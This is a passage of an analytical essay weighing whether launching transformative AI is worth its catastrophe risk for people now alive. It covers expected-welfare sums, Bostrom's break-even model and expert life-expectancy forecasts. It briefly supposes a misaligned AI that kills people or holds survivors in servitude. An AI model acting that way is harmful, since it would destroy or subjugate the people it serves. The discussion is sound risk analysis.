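# Would life under transformative AI be good? Expected welfare and the weight of expert forecasts

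## What it means to ask whether life under advanced AI would be good

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The most extreme form is superintelligence, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI that can do any cognitive work at far beyond human level. Many people who expect such systems in their lifetime think the systems could cure most diseases and lengthen life, but could also kill everyone. Much of the argument about how to weigh those prospects began with individuals asking how long they should expect to live, whether to pay for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later), and whether to have children. Formal models that take the standpoint of people now alive came later.

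Suppose a woman of 40 expects transformative AI within ten years and wants to know what to expect of the rest of her life. She could be asking whether that life will be worth living, averaged over the ways things might go, whether it will be better than her baseline, which is the life she would have if nobody built transformative AI, or whether people should build it, or hurry to. People tend to phrase all three questions as "will AI be good for us?", which makes it easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all. Her life under AI can be well worth living and still be a worse prospect than her baseline. It can also be a better prospect without that being a reason to build AI now.

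### The expected-welfare sum

People who considered paying for cryonics faced a smaller version of her problem. Cryonics works only if many things all go right, so they estimated a probability for each and multiplied. *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* does this, and likens its calculation to a formula inspired by the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations in the same way. One reader wanted error bars, and offered 50% plus or minus 49 for the chance that nobody could ever extract all the information in a frozen brain. Another replied that error bars do not help in deciding whether to sign up. That seems right for a plain expected value, since only the central estimates are multiplied.

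Advanced AI changes several links of that chain. In *annabelle's shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, annabelle pointed out that a catastrophe that kills everyone would also destroy the frozen people, and that a hostile AI might be the one to revive them. But *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* argues that if AI arrives soon, society has to keep the freezers running for less time.

Zerner (2021), in *How much should we value life?*, extended the multiplication to a whole life. He multiplied the chance of living until superintelligence arrives by the chance that the world after it is good, the number of years he would then live, and the value of each year. Even a 10% chance of living 100,000 years gives an expectation of 10,000 years. With so much life at stake, he doubted that driving was worth it, because the yearly cost of the risk of dying on the road rose from about $250 to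 about $25,000. Zerner didn't need a baseline, because he took the arrival of AI for granted and asked how carefully to guard his life until then. The woman of 40 needs one to know whether to welcome AI or regret it.

Expected welfare is the same multiplication in general form. For each outcome she takes its probability, multiplies it by the years she would live in it and by a quality weight, and adds up the results:

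expected welfare = sum over all outcomes of (probability × years × quality weight)

A quality weight measures how good a year of life is, and multiplying years by their weights gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. In Zerner's example, someone might value a year in their prime at $200,000 and a year in their late eighties with cancer at $30,000. If the prime year has a weight of 1, the later one has a weight of 0.15. Without weights, a very long life would count as a very good one whatever it was like. *Is death bad?* (2018), a blog essay in favour of life extension, mentions the Cumaean Sibyl, to whom Apollo granted a long life without lasting youth. The weight of her years fell as she shrivelled until only her voice remained.

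For the woman of 40, the simplest version has three outcomes. In the first, alignment succeeds, and she lives longer and somewhat better than people do now. In the second, everyone dies soon after AI arrives. In the third, people survive but live badly, for example under a regime that nobody can remove.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, including when it is more capable than they are. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a narrower use, in which a system is aligned once it reliably carries out the tasks that users give it. A system aligned in this narrower sense could still serve its users at everyone else's expense,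 so "alignment succeeds" in the table below means a success that also turns out well for her.

All the numbers are invented. They cover her life from age 50, when AI arrives, because the ten years before that are the same in both futures and cancel out. A weight of 1 means a year as good as an ordinary year of her present life.

| Outcome | Probability | Years lived | Quality weight | Contribution |
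|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 40% | 50 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Everyone dies | 40% | 0 | none | 0 |
| People survive badly | 20% | 20 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 100% | | | 26 |

Her expected welfare under AI is 26 quality-adjusted years. Without AI she would live to 80, which is 30 more years at a weight of 1, so her baseline is 30. On these numbers, life under AI is worth living because its expected welfare is comfortably above zero, but she should still regret AI's arrival because it lowers her expected welfare by four quality-adjusted years.

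The verdict is sensitive to how many years she would get after a success. If medicine gave her 100 years instead of 50, the total would be 50 and she would come out well ahead. The verdict changes at about 58 years, so two people who agree on every probability in the table will disagree about whether AI is good news for her if one expects her to get 55 years and the other expects 65.

The baseline is also a forecast. Ordinary medical progress might give her 40 more years instead of 30, so AI would have to do more to leave her better off. A war or an engineered pandemic might make the baseline worse. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that forgoing superintelligence is itself risky, because people would go on dying of disease and age and civilisation would stay exposed to other dangers.

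### The zero point and the cost of death

The zero point is the level of welfare at which a life is neither better nor worse for the person than not living. A life that people call bad may still be above it. In the table, the years of bad survival have a weight of 0.5, which means they are half as good as her years now and still worth having. Below the zero point, weights are negative, so more years make the total worse. Zerner's outcomes never fall below zero because he assumes that people would choose to die rather than stay in a world worse than death. That assumption fails if people lose the ability to choose.

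Zero is the correct score for death in the table, though it can look much too lenient for the killing of everyone. It is correct only because the AI side is later compared with the baseline. A dead woman lives no further years, so the catastrophe adds nothing to the AI side. The 30 years she loses are counted in the baseline, which the AI side must exceed to come out better.

She could also calculate each outcome as a gain or loss relative to the baseline. A success is worth 60 to her (50 years at 1.2), which is 30 more than the baseline. Bad survival is worth 10, or 20 less than the baseline. Death is then a loss of 30, and the weighted total is 12 − 12 − 4 = −4, the same four-year loss as before. Mixing the two methods causes errors. If she measures the other outcomes as gains and losses but enters death as zero, the result is +8, which wrongly favors AI. If she enters death as −30 and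 then subtracts the baseline from it again, she counts the same lost years twice and gets −16. Bostrom uses the same form as the table. A failed launch adds no years, and the remaining years of ordinary life are on the other side of his inequality.

All of this assumes that death is bad for her because of the good years it takes away. *Is death bad?* takes a similar view, arguing that people would be better off if they could choose to postpone death, perhaps indefinitely. Not everyone accepts this assumption. One respondent to the forum question *Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* could not understand being content with less than a century, and thought it better to have fewer people who die until everyone can live vastly longer. On that view, each death is a harm in addition to the lost years, so anyone who holds it needs to add another negative term to the sum.

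### Whose welfare counts

So far the calculation covers one woman who already exists. To extend it to everyone, she has to decide whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count. On the impersonal view, the welfare of all possible future beings counts, including those whose existence depends on our choices. Which view she takes hardly affects her own expectations, but it does affect how bad extinction would be, because on the impersonal view the loss includes the lives of all the later generations who would have followed, as well as the remaining decades of the people now alive.

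She can compare her own life under AI with the life she would have without it. But if she is thinking of having a child, that child would otherwise never exist, so the relevant test for the child's life is the zero point. Wise (2024) reasons this way in *Raising children on the eve of AI*. Wise finds it fairly clear that a reasonably happy life that ends early is better for the person than no life, and thinks that even 5, 10 or 20 more years would be very worthwhile for her own children.

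In the invented numbers, a child with ten ordinary years before AI arrives and the woman's own prospects afterwards would have an expected welfare of 36. That is much less than a normal life of 80 years, but the parents cannot give a child such a life if they are right about AI. Compared with zero, the figure for never being born, 36 is a large gain. Wise's reasoning assumes that the worst case is death, not dystopia or torture, and she says that she has not properly thought through the population ethics of that. Someone who holds the person-affecting view strictly will object to counting the 36 as a gain at all, since a child who never exists loses nothing, and the 36 good years are then no reason to create her.

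*Is the AI timeline too short to have children?* raises a different worry, that happiness without a future would be false and meaningless. A parent of a toddler replied that they remembered childhood joy as being about books and games, not the future. The only way I can see to include the worry in the sum is as a lower quality weight, and the parent's reply is a good reason not to lower it. Another respondent had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, and was still having a child that year. That respondent accepted one argument from short timelines: the first years of parenthood are exhausting and the rewards come later, so someone who gives a lot of weight to disaster within two years has some reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant. This burden falls on the parents, so it belongs in their sum rather than the child's.

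### From a good prospect to a reason to build

*Cryonics support is a cached thought?* quotes the view that every day of delay in reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans, brings pain and death that AGI could have prevented. On this view, anyone who needlessly delays AGI therefore has blood on their hands. That conclusion depends heavily on whether the delay is needless. The argument compares a world with AI to a world without it, but the choice is often between AI now and AI later.

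In the more hopeful version of the invented numbers, a success gives the woman 100 years, never building AI is worth 30 years to her, and launching it at once is worth 50. Suppose a five-year wait would raise the chance of success from 40% to 60% and cut the chance that everyone dies from 40% to 20%. Waiting would then be worth about 77 years to her, counting the five ordinary years and deducting for a 3% chance that she dies during them. Launching at once is therefore better for her than never launching, but worse than waiting.

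A man of 85 might disagree with her and be right about his own case. If his chance of dying during the wait is 40%, and his prospects after a launch are otherwise the same as hers, waiting is worth about 48 to him and launching at once is worth 50. Calculating what is best for each person doesn't settle what to do when their interests conflict.

She is also limited in what she can do with the answer, because nearly all of the outcome is beyond her control. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* argues that people should not overturn their whole life plans because AI might destroy humanity, partly because they are so receptive to the idea that the end is near. She may have no decision to make about launching AI but still need the expected-welfare sum for decisions about children or savings.

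Formal models are mostly about that launch decision. Bostrom notes that earlier ones mainly took the impersonal view, and he describes several. In 2003 he showed that even very long delays to technological development can in theory be worth it if they reduce existential risk. Binder's 2021 model compares the background danger that builds up while humanity waits with the one-off danger of the transition to superintelligence. In Jones's 2024 model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls.

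Bostrom's 2026 model takes the person-affecting view instead, so it comes closest to the 40-year-old woman's question. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for people now alive. He also says that the analysis alone does not imply particular policies, because nobody fully controls the timing and attempts to change it could make it worse.

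## How much risk a longer life would justify

Bostrom's claim that people now alive should often accept a high probability of catastrophe starts from a very simple model, in which humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. If it launches, everyone dies at once with probability x, and otherwise everyone gets a much longer life. He later adds delay, discounting of future years and risk aversion, but the paper's most striking figure, a tolerable risk of 97%, comes from this first version.

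### Deriving the break-even risk

Bostrom estimates that the average living person would have 40 more years without superintelligence. He takes global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, and rounds. The result is probably a bit low, since anyone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood, but an extra five years would hardly change what follows.

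Bostrom gives people a life expectancy of about 1,400 years with superintelligence. He bases this on the hazard rate, or chance of dying per year, of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries. Their rate is about 0.05% to 0.08%, mostly from external causes rather than disease. The rate normally climbs with age, but Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold it at about 0.07% for good. When the hazard rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. About 7% of people would still die in the first hundred years, and half within about 970 years. He calls the assumption conservative because superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections, and because he ignores more radical possibilities such as copying minds into computers. He assumes in the model that medicine could hold the rate this low.

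Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The left side is the chance of surviving the launch multiplied by the years a survivor gets. Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97%. A 3% chance of survival is enough, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, two more than the baseline.

The general version lets quality differ as well. Call the hazard rate before the launch m0 and the rate after a successful one m1, and call the quality weights before and after q0 and q1. Without a launch, people can expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years. After a success they can expect q1/m1. Launching is better when

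(1 − x) × q1/m1 > q0/m0

Multiplying both sides by m1/q1 leaves 1 − x alone on the left. The break-even risk, at which launching leaves expected welfare unchanged from the baseline, is therefore

x = 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0)

With equal weights, m0 = 1/40 = 0.025 and m1 = 1/1,400 ≈ 0.0007, which gives 97.1% again.

A constant hazard rate poorly describes current mortality. At 2.5% a year, 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, whereas the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year. This inaccuracy doesn't affect the result when the options are now or never, because the calculation uses only the average number of remaining years. It matters more in his later models, where deaths during a wait are the main disadvantage of waiting.

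### How much of the 97% is the assumed lifespan

Bostrom also calculates the result if a successful launch adds only 20 years, perhaps because aging itself remains untreated. The table compares some of his results with those for two smaller gains that he does not include. All assume a baseline of 40 years.

| Years after a successful launch | Quality compared with now | Break-even risk | Origin of the figure |
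|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | the same | 97.1% | Bostrom |
| 1,400 | twice as good | 98.6% | Bostrom |
| 60 | the same | 33.3% | Bostrom |
| 60 | twice as good | 66.7% | Bostrom |
| 60 | ten times as good | 93.3% | Bostrom |
| 50 | the same | 20% | arithmetic from his formula |
| 45 | the same | 11.1% | arithmetic from his formula |

When quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk is the number of years gained divided by the total years a survivor gets. Gaining 20 years for a total of 60 gives a break-even risk of one third, and gaining five for a total of 45 gives one ninth. The 97% is 1,360 divided by 1,400. It follows directly from the assumed lifespan, so a reader who finds it hard to believe has more reason to question the 1,400 years than the algebra.

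The formula can also be used to find the lifespan that would compensate for a given risk. To break even on a 10% risk, people would need to live a little over 44 years after a success. A 50% risk requires 80 years and a 90% risk requires 400. Beyond 1,400 years the break-even risk barely rises, reaching only 99.7% at 14,000 years. In most cases, the answer therefore depends on whether people would live for 60 years or 400, and it isn't worth debating here whether they would live for one millennium or ten.

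Doubting the long lifespan lowers the break-even risk less than one might expect. Suppose someone thinks a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years and would otherwise bring 60. The average is then 194 years, and the break-even risk is 79%. With only a 1% chance of 1,400 years, it is still about 45%, well above the 33% that 60 years alone would justify. Even a small chance of an enormous lifespan greatly raises the expected value, as it did when Zerner multiplied 100,000 years by 10%. A sceptic has to rule out very long lives almost entirely, or argue that the thousandth year should count less than the fortieth, which is a question about risk aversion.

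Better quality of life barely changes the break-even risk when lives are very long. Doubling quality raises it from 97.1% to 98.6%, whereas with 60 years of life the same doubling raises it from 33% to 67%. It's hard to say what a life twice as good would be, but one way to define it is by how much time a person would give up to have it. If a year is twice as good, half a year of it should be worth a full year of life as it is now. Bostrom cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses it to show how much old people value staying alive, but it also implies that, for those patients, a year in excellent health was worth at most 12/11 of a year in their current condition, or about 9% more. With that ratio and 60 years of life, the break-even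 risk is 39%, much closer to the 33% for no improvement than to the 67% for a doubling. Life after superintelligence might also improve in ways unrelated to health, which the patients were not asked about.

### Surgery and Russian roulette

Some critics of the race to superintelligence compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom mentions Hunt and Yampolskiy, who argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than the game, but he thinks the comparison is misplaced. He instead compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health.

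The two comparisons differ in what happens to someone who declines. A person who puts the revolver down returns to an ordinary life, which pulling the trigger would not have improved. A patient who refuses the operation dies soon. Bostrom thinks humanity is in the patient's position, because he regards the baseline as dangerous in itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

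The break-even formula can represent both comparisons. In Russian roulette the player gains no years, so the break-even risk is zero. One bullet in six chambers is a risk of about 17%, and a player with 40 years left would break even if surviving the game added eight years of life.

Suppose the surgery patient has six months left. To match an increase from 40 to 1,400 years, a successful operation has to multiply that time by 35, which gives the patient seventeen and a half years. Many people would take a serious risk for that. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, though, the matching operation would turn six months into nine. The patient would then break even at a one-in-three chance of dying during surgery, and few surgeons would recommend the operation. The baseline isn't safe, as the surgery analogy implies, but most of the analogy's persuasive force comes from the same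 long lifespan that produces the 97%, so it can't count as a second argument for taking the risk.

It also leaves out that other people, including the patient's children, survive a failed operation, while nobody survives a failed AI launch. A strict person-affecting view gives no extra weight to that difference.

In the copy of the paper on his own site, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy he writes "plausible". "Plausible" seems right, because the inequality follows from assumed values for the lifespans and the risk, and nobody has measured either.

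### The lives that survivors would get

Bostrom assumes that both quality weights are positive, and the formula fails otherwise. If life after the launch were worse than death, no value of x could make launching worthwhile. But putting a negative q1 into the formula gives a break-even risk above 100%, because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Readers on LessWrong raised the possibility of life worse than death. One objected that the model compares ordinary life, long life and death, but neglects a future in which AI leaves large numbers of people in inescapable servitude.

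Survivors' lives need not be that bad to change the answer. For the woman of 40, a success worth 60 quality-adjusted years against a baseline of 30 would give a break-even risk of 50%, above her 40% chance of dying in a catastrophe. Yet her full sum was below the baseline because it included a 20% chance that people survive but live badly, an outcome the go/no-go model leaves out.

The same gap affects another claim in the paper. Bostrom points out that x is the probability of extinction, not of misalignment, and that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He concludes that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%". Suppose that a system is certain to be misaligned and has a 50% chance of killing everyone. Then x is 50%, well under the threshold. But launching it would be worthwhile only if the survivors could expect at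 least 80 years as good as their present ones, even though the system would not reliably pursue what anybody intended. The 1,400-year figure was an assumption about successful launches, and applying it to failed launches that leave survivors would need a separate argument.

The model also gives every survivor the same long life. If a successful launch instead gave 1,400 years to 1% of people and left everyone else with their usual 40, the average would be just under 54 years and the break-even risk about 25%. At that risk, 99% of people would face a one-in-four chance of death with no chance of a longer life. Their life expectancy would fall from 40 years to 30, while the average for humanity stayed the same. Bostrom accepts that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he puts the issue outside the scope of his paper.

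People also differ in how many years they have left. If everyone stood to gain 20 years, a young adult with 60 years left would break even at a 25% risk, and an old person with six years left at 77%. A 30% risk would then be acceptable on average, since a person with 40 years left would break even at 33%, but it would reduce the young adult's expected years of life.

### The expected fraction killed

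In footnote 21, Bostrom says that his probability of doom refers to extinction in a scenario with two outcomes, and that more generally it could be the expected fraction of the human population that dies at the launch. A 20% chance that half of humanity dies, for example, would then count as a 10% probability of doom. The two readings imply the same risk for any one person, provided that chance decides who dies. Her risk is 97% if there is a 97% probability that everyone is killed, or if 97% of people, chosen at random, are certain to be killed.

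A reader on LessWrong thought that this footnote undermined much of the argument. Under the go/no-go model, it would be worth killing 97% of people now if that extended the lives of the other 3% to 1,400 years. Of eight billion people, 7.76 billion would die, and the remaining 240 million would have 336 billion years of life between them. Without the killing, the eight billion would have 320 billion years between them. The reader expected that people would overwhelmingly find such a deal morally reprehensible, however many years of life it added.

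The second step of the objection is that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble on extinction worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% of humanity could have descendants. So a person who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble, unless they are purely selfish. The reader tried to rule out some obvious replies, for instance by having chance select whole clusters of families and friends, so that survivors would not lose everyone they loved.

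Bostrom replied that the model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it would be highly misleading to say so. It shows only that launching increases life expectancy up to that level of risk, under the given assumptions. It leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, which is one reason he went on to build more complicated models. He also gave two reasons for treating killing a random part of the population differently from allowing technology to progress. The killing may be worse even when the consequences are equal, and a lottery gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

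The reader replied that by "acceptable" he had meant acceptable according to the model, and that the later models had the same problem at lower risks. For instance, if the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 5% a year, launch in the version that allows delay still comes with a 32% risk remaining.

Bostrom's reply is correct about what the inequality proves, but it is in tension with the wording of his own paper. The table headings call these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk", and the abstract describes high catastrophe probabilities as often "worth accepting". His distinction between killing people and letting technology progress is also weaker than it looks, because a launch is something particular people do, and in the reader's example they know beforehand how many will die. His point about equality is better, because it gives a real reason to prefer a risk that everyone shares,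 just as concern for future generations gives a reason to prefer that some people survive. But the calculation includes neither reason, and it gives the two deals the same score.

The woman of 40 can still use the model to assess her own prospects, because her chance of dying is x on either reading. But it doesn't show whether anyone may impose that chance on her, or on the people who would bear the loss if she were one of the lucky 3%.

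Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, makes a related objection in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that the analysis counts the well-being of people alive today but mostly ignores what those people want, including what they want for later generations. He thinks that ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would most likely be baffled by the question rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. That is a guess, and he offers no survey to support it. Still, he identifies a gap in the analysis that a longer lifespan wouldn't close, because a person can want humanity to continue without expecting to be there. Haggstrom also fears that policymakers will treat the analysis as guidance, and complains that it doesn't address consent.

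Bostrom claims less for the person-affecting stance than his critics suppose. He wrote on LessWrong that it might be one component of a more plausible view, and so was worth working out separately, but that he would not argue that it is the correct stance or the one he would endorse all things considered. Another reader replied that the choice of stance had already settled the answer, and that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. On Bostrom's numbers, a generation with 40 years left to live should have taken any such gamble with more than about a 3% chance of success, even if failure meant that nobody would ever be born again.

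## How long and how well people would live

The break-even risk depends mostly on how many years people would live after a successful launch, and Bostrom assumed 1,400. In the summer of 2026, a large panel of experts forecast US life expectancy at birth in 2100 if AI advanced quickly. The median forecast was 95 years, 16 more than actual life expectancy in 2023.

### What the panel forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. Of the 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, generalists with a measured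 record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the American public. For most quantities, members give a median and a range, and write down their reasons.

The tenth survey, Wave 10, ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and asked about the benefits of AI. A month earlier, the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) had asked about harms. Members gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In the wording that Murphy and colleagues used for the first survey, AI under slow progress is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds a new solution to a hard problem, and it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person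 eight hours. Under rapid progress, AI can surpass the best human minds. It finishes years of research in months, weeks or days, designs cancer cures for individual patients and outperforms every freelance programmer. When the panel first considered these scenarios in 2025, the average expert expected 23% of members to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched what had happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results of Wave 10. The median expert put US life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress, compared with 79 in 2023. For tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, the median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. Most groups of forecasters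 expected life satisfaction to change little in any AI scenario, from a world average of 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040. No median in any scenario was above 6.1.

A reduction of 1.15 million deaths a year would greatly benefit the people spared and their families, but it is less than 2% of the current 62 million deaths a year, so it would change average life expectancy very little. Many forecasters doubted that new drugs would be the main cause of the decline. They blamed poverty and weak health systems for the deaths, and several thought AI would help chiefly by making poor regions richer. Doctors can already cure tuberculosis and malaria and control HIV, which supports the forecasters' view that drug discovery isn't the main obstacle.

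### What 95 years means for someone alive now

The panel predicted period life expectancy, which demographers calculate from the death rates of a single year. A figure of 95 for 2100 means that a baby would live 95 years on average if the death rates of 2100 applied throughout its life. The woman of 40 would be 114 by then. Her prospects depend on death rates over the next half century, before most of the forecast improvement happens.

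If life expectancy rose in a straight line from 2023, then in 2066, when she turns 80, it would be about 88 under rapid progress and 82 under slow progress, a gap of less than six years rather than ten. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, which tracks people by year of birth, supports a similar figure. Among those born from 1900 to 1938, each generation lived 0.46 years longer than the one born a year before. For those born from 1939 to 2000, life expectancy is forecast to rise 37% to 52% more slowly, depending on the method. Doubling the future improvement in death rates raises one forecast gain from 0.2 years per generation to 0.32. Over the 48 birth years between 1938 and 1986, when she was born, that difference adds up to roughly six years.

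A gain of six years is far smaller than a gain of 1,360. A person with 40 years left who stood to gain six would break even at a catastrophe risk of about 13%, well below Bostrom's 97%. On these forecasts, most of the case for accepting a high risk disappears.

The figure of 95 years is not enough on its own, because it is a median. A forecaster could give it and still see a 10% chance that medicine defeats aging, which would be enough to dominate the expected number of years. A median also leaves out any catastrophe that the forecaster thinks less likely than not. So 95 years belongs in the row of her table for futures that go reasonably well, and she has to enter the chance of disaster separately.

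If Americans in 2100 generally had the medicine that Bostrom describes, their period life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. The median expert evidently thinks such a life expectancy is less likely than not, even after seventy years with AI that can outdo the best human scientists.

### Whether medicine can treat aging

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that sufficiently powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He thought human lifespan might double to about 150, and noted that life expectancy had already nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from around 40 to 75.

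The past rise in life expectancy is a poor precedent because it was so fast only while medicine and public health were saving the young, and rich countries have few early deaths left to prevent. William Mair, who studies the biology of aging, makes this point in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health interview *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). More people than ever now reach old age, but their bodies don't maintain themselves much longer than their ancestors' did. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025) measured this in another way in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*. Populations with low death rates in youth tend to have rates that climb more steeply later, so the rates of all populations converge at some advanced age. In industrialized countries with good records, that age is 95 to 100, about where researchers put it more than thirty years ago.

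Olshansky and colleagues took the pessimistic argument furthest in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024). They studied deaths between 1990 and 2019 in countries where people live longest. Average life expectancy rose more slowly than before, and the maximum lifespan did not change. According to *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, an article in the German sports medicine journal sportärztezeitung, they thought at most 15% of women and 5% of men were likely to reach 100. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he had predicted this slowdown in 1990.

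Other predictions of a limit have been less accurate. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* describes how many people in the 1960s thought death rates could fall little further, because medicine had nearly eliminated deaths from infectious disease. Better prevention and treatment of heart disease then lowered death rates again. Life expectancy is still rising in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland where it was already among the highest.

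Mair accepts the figures of Olshansky and colleagues but points out that nobody was trying to slow aging during those thirty years, so the record can't show whether slowing it is possible. Olshansky and colleagues also conclude that radical life extension is implausible this century unless someone can slow biological aging. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would do this. The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, and the data are mainly evidence against expecting very long lives from ordinary medicine.

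The evidence that aging is treatable comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* reports that silencing a single gene nearly doubled a worm's lifespan, and that resetting the chemical markers that control genes lengthened the remaining lives of old animals. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that drugs and diets that slow aging extend both the average and maximum lifespan of animals, and that the human maximum looks fixed only because doctors treat diseases one at a time. Mair is more cautious. When asked whether people will one day live to 300, he said the only responsible answer was that he didn't know yet.

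Different ways of treating aging would lead to very different lifespans. *Life Extension via Genetic/Drug Interventions Occurs by Delaying the Onset of Aging* (Phillips, Sedore and colleagues, 2024) reports that four genetic changes and three drugs that lengthen life delayed the start of aging but didn't slow it afterward. If treatments for people worked the same way, they would add a fixed number of years, and death rates would then climb as steeply as before.

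The table shows how much this matters for someone aged 25. The calculations use a death rate of 0.07% a year at that age, doubling every nine years, which reproduces present life expectancy in rich countries fairly well. They are illustrative and not taken from any source.

| Effect of treatment | Average years left at 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Aging starts 20 years later | 73 |
| Aging proceeds at half speed | 91 |
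| Aging stops | about 1,400 |

Halving the speed of aging would be a major medical advance, but it would give people only about a fifteenth of Bostrom's figure. Stopping aging would not be enough for older people, who would also need treatments to reverse the damage that has already built up.

Supporters of radical life extension reply that a complete cure isn't needed at the start. In a debate over whether science could extend lifespan by more than 30%, de Grey (2004), in *Escape Velocity*, sided with Leon Kass, a bioethicist who fears extreme life extension but agreed that modest successes often lead to much larger ones. The title refers to the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining lives every year, so that a partial treatment keeps them alive until a better one is ready. The panel's rapid scenario implies a gain of about 0.2 years per year, so progress would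 have to be about five times faster to reach that point. This gap is one measure of how much more Bostrom and Amodei expect from AI than the median expert does.

### Trials, rollout and the strength of the AI

An effective treatment can take years to reach patients. In their background information for the panel, Murphy and colleagues cited an analysis of drug trials between 2011 and 2020, in which drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first phase of human testing to approval. If the rapid scenario came true at the end of 2030 and an AI discovered a treatment for aging the next day, the treatment would be approved in 2041 at that pace. The woman of 40 would then be 55, and the man of 85 would probably have died before reaching 100.

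Trials for aging may take even longer than most. Mair says a definitive test of whether eating less slows human aging would have to follow hundreds of people throughout their lives, which researchers can't do. They can instead measure biological age, which is how worn a body is compared with others of the same age, but regulators would have to trust that a better score leads to a longer life. AI could improve the odds that a drug succeeds. The panel also saw a consulting firm's finding that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase of trials, against 40% to 65% historically, although only 24 had got that far. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%.

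Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that a powerful treatment shows its effect quickly. This is convincing for a drug that shrinks tumours, but less so for one that healthy 50-year-olds take to avoid dying at 85, unless the drug visibly makes them younger.

The time needed for trials and rollout can't explain a median of 95 in 2100, because 70 years is enough for several rounds of testing. The panel may have been imagining a weaker AI than Bostrom's. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives, which puts it level with the best people in those fields rather than far beyond them. But the scenario describes 2030, and systems that finish years of research in days would presumably also improve AI. If the description is taken literally, something close to superintelligence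 should arrive long before 2100.

Some members' reasons suggest that they were extending familiar trends instead. They argued that the US could catch up with Monaco and San Marino, where people already live longer than Americans. That is a sensible way to predict American life expectancy in an ordinary century, but it doesn't account for automated scientists. The economic forecasts look similar. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave growth of 10% or more only a one-in-ten chance. The forecast of 95 years is therefore good evidence of what experts expect from fast AI progress as they picture it, but weak evidence about life after superintelligence.

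### Whether the extra years would be good ones

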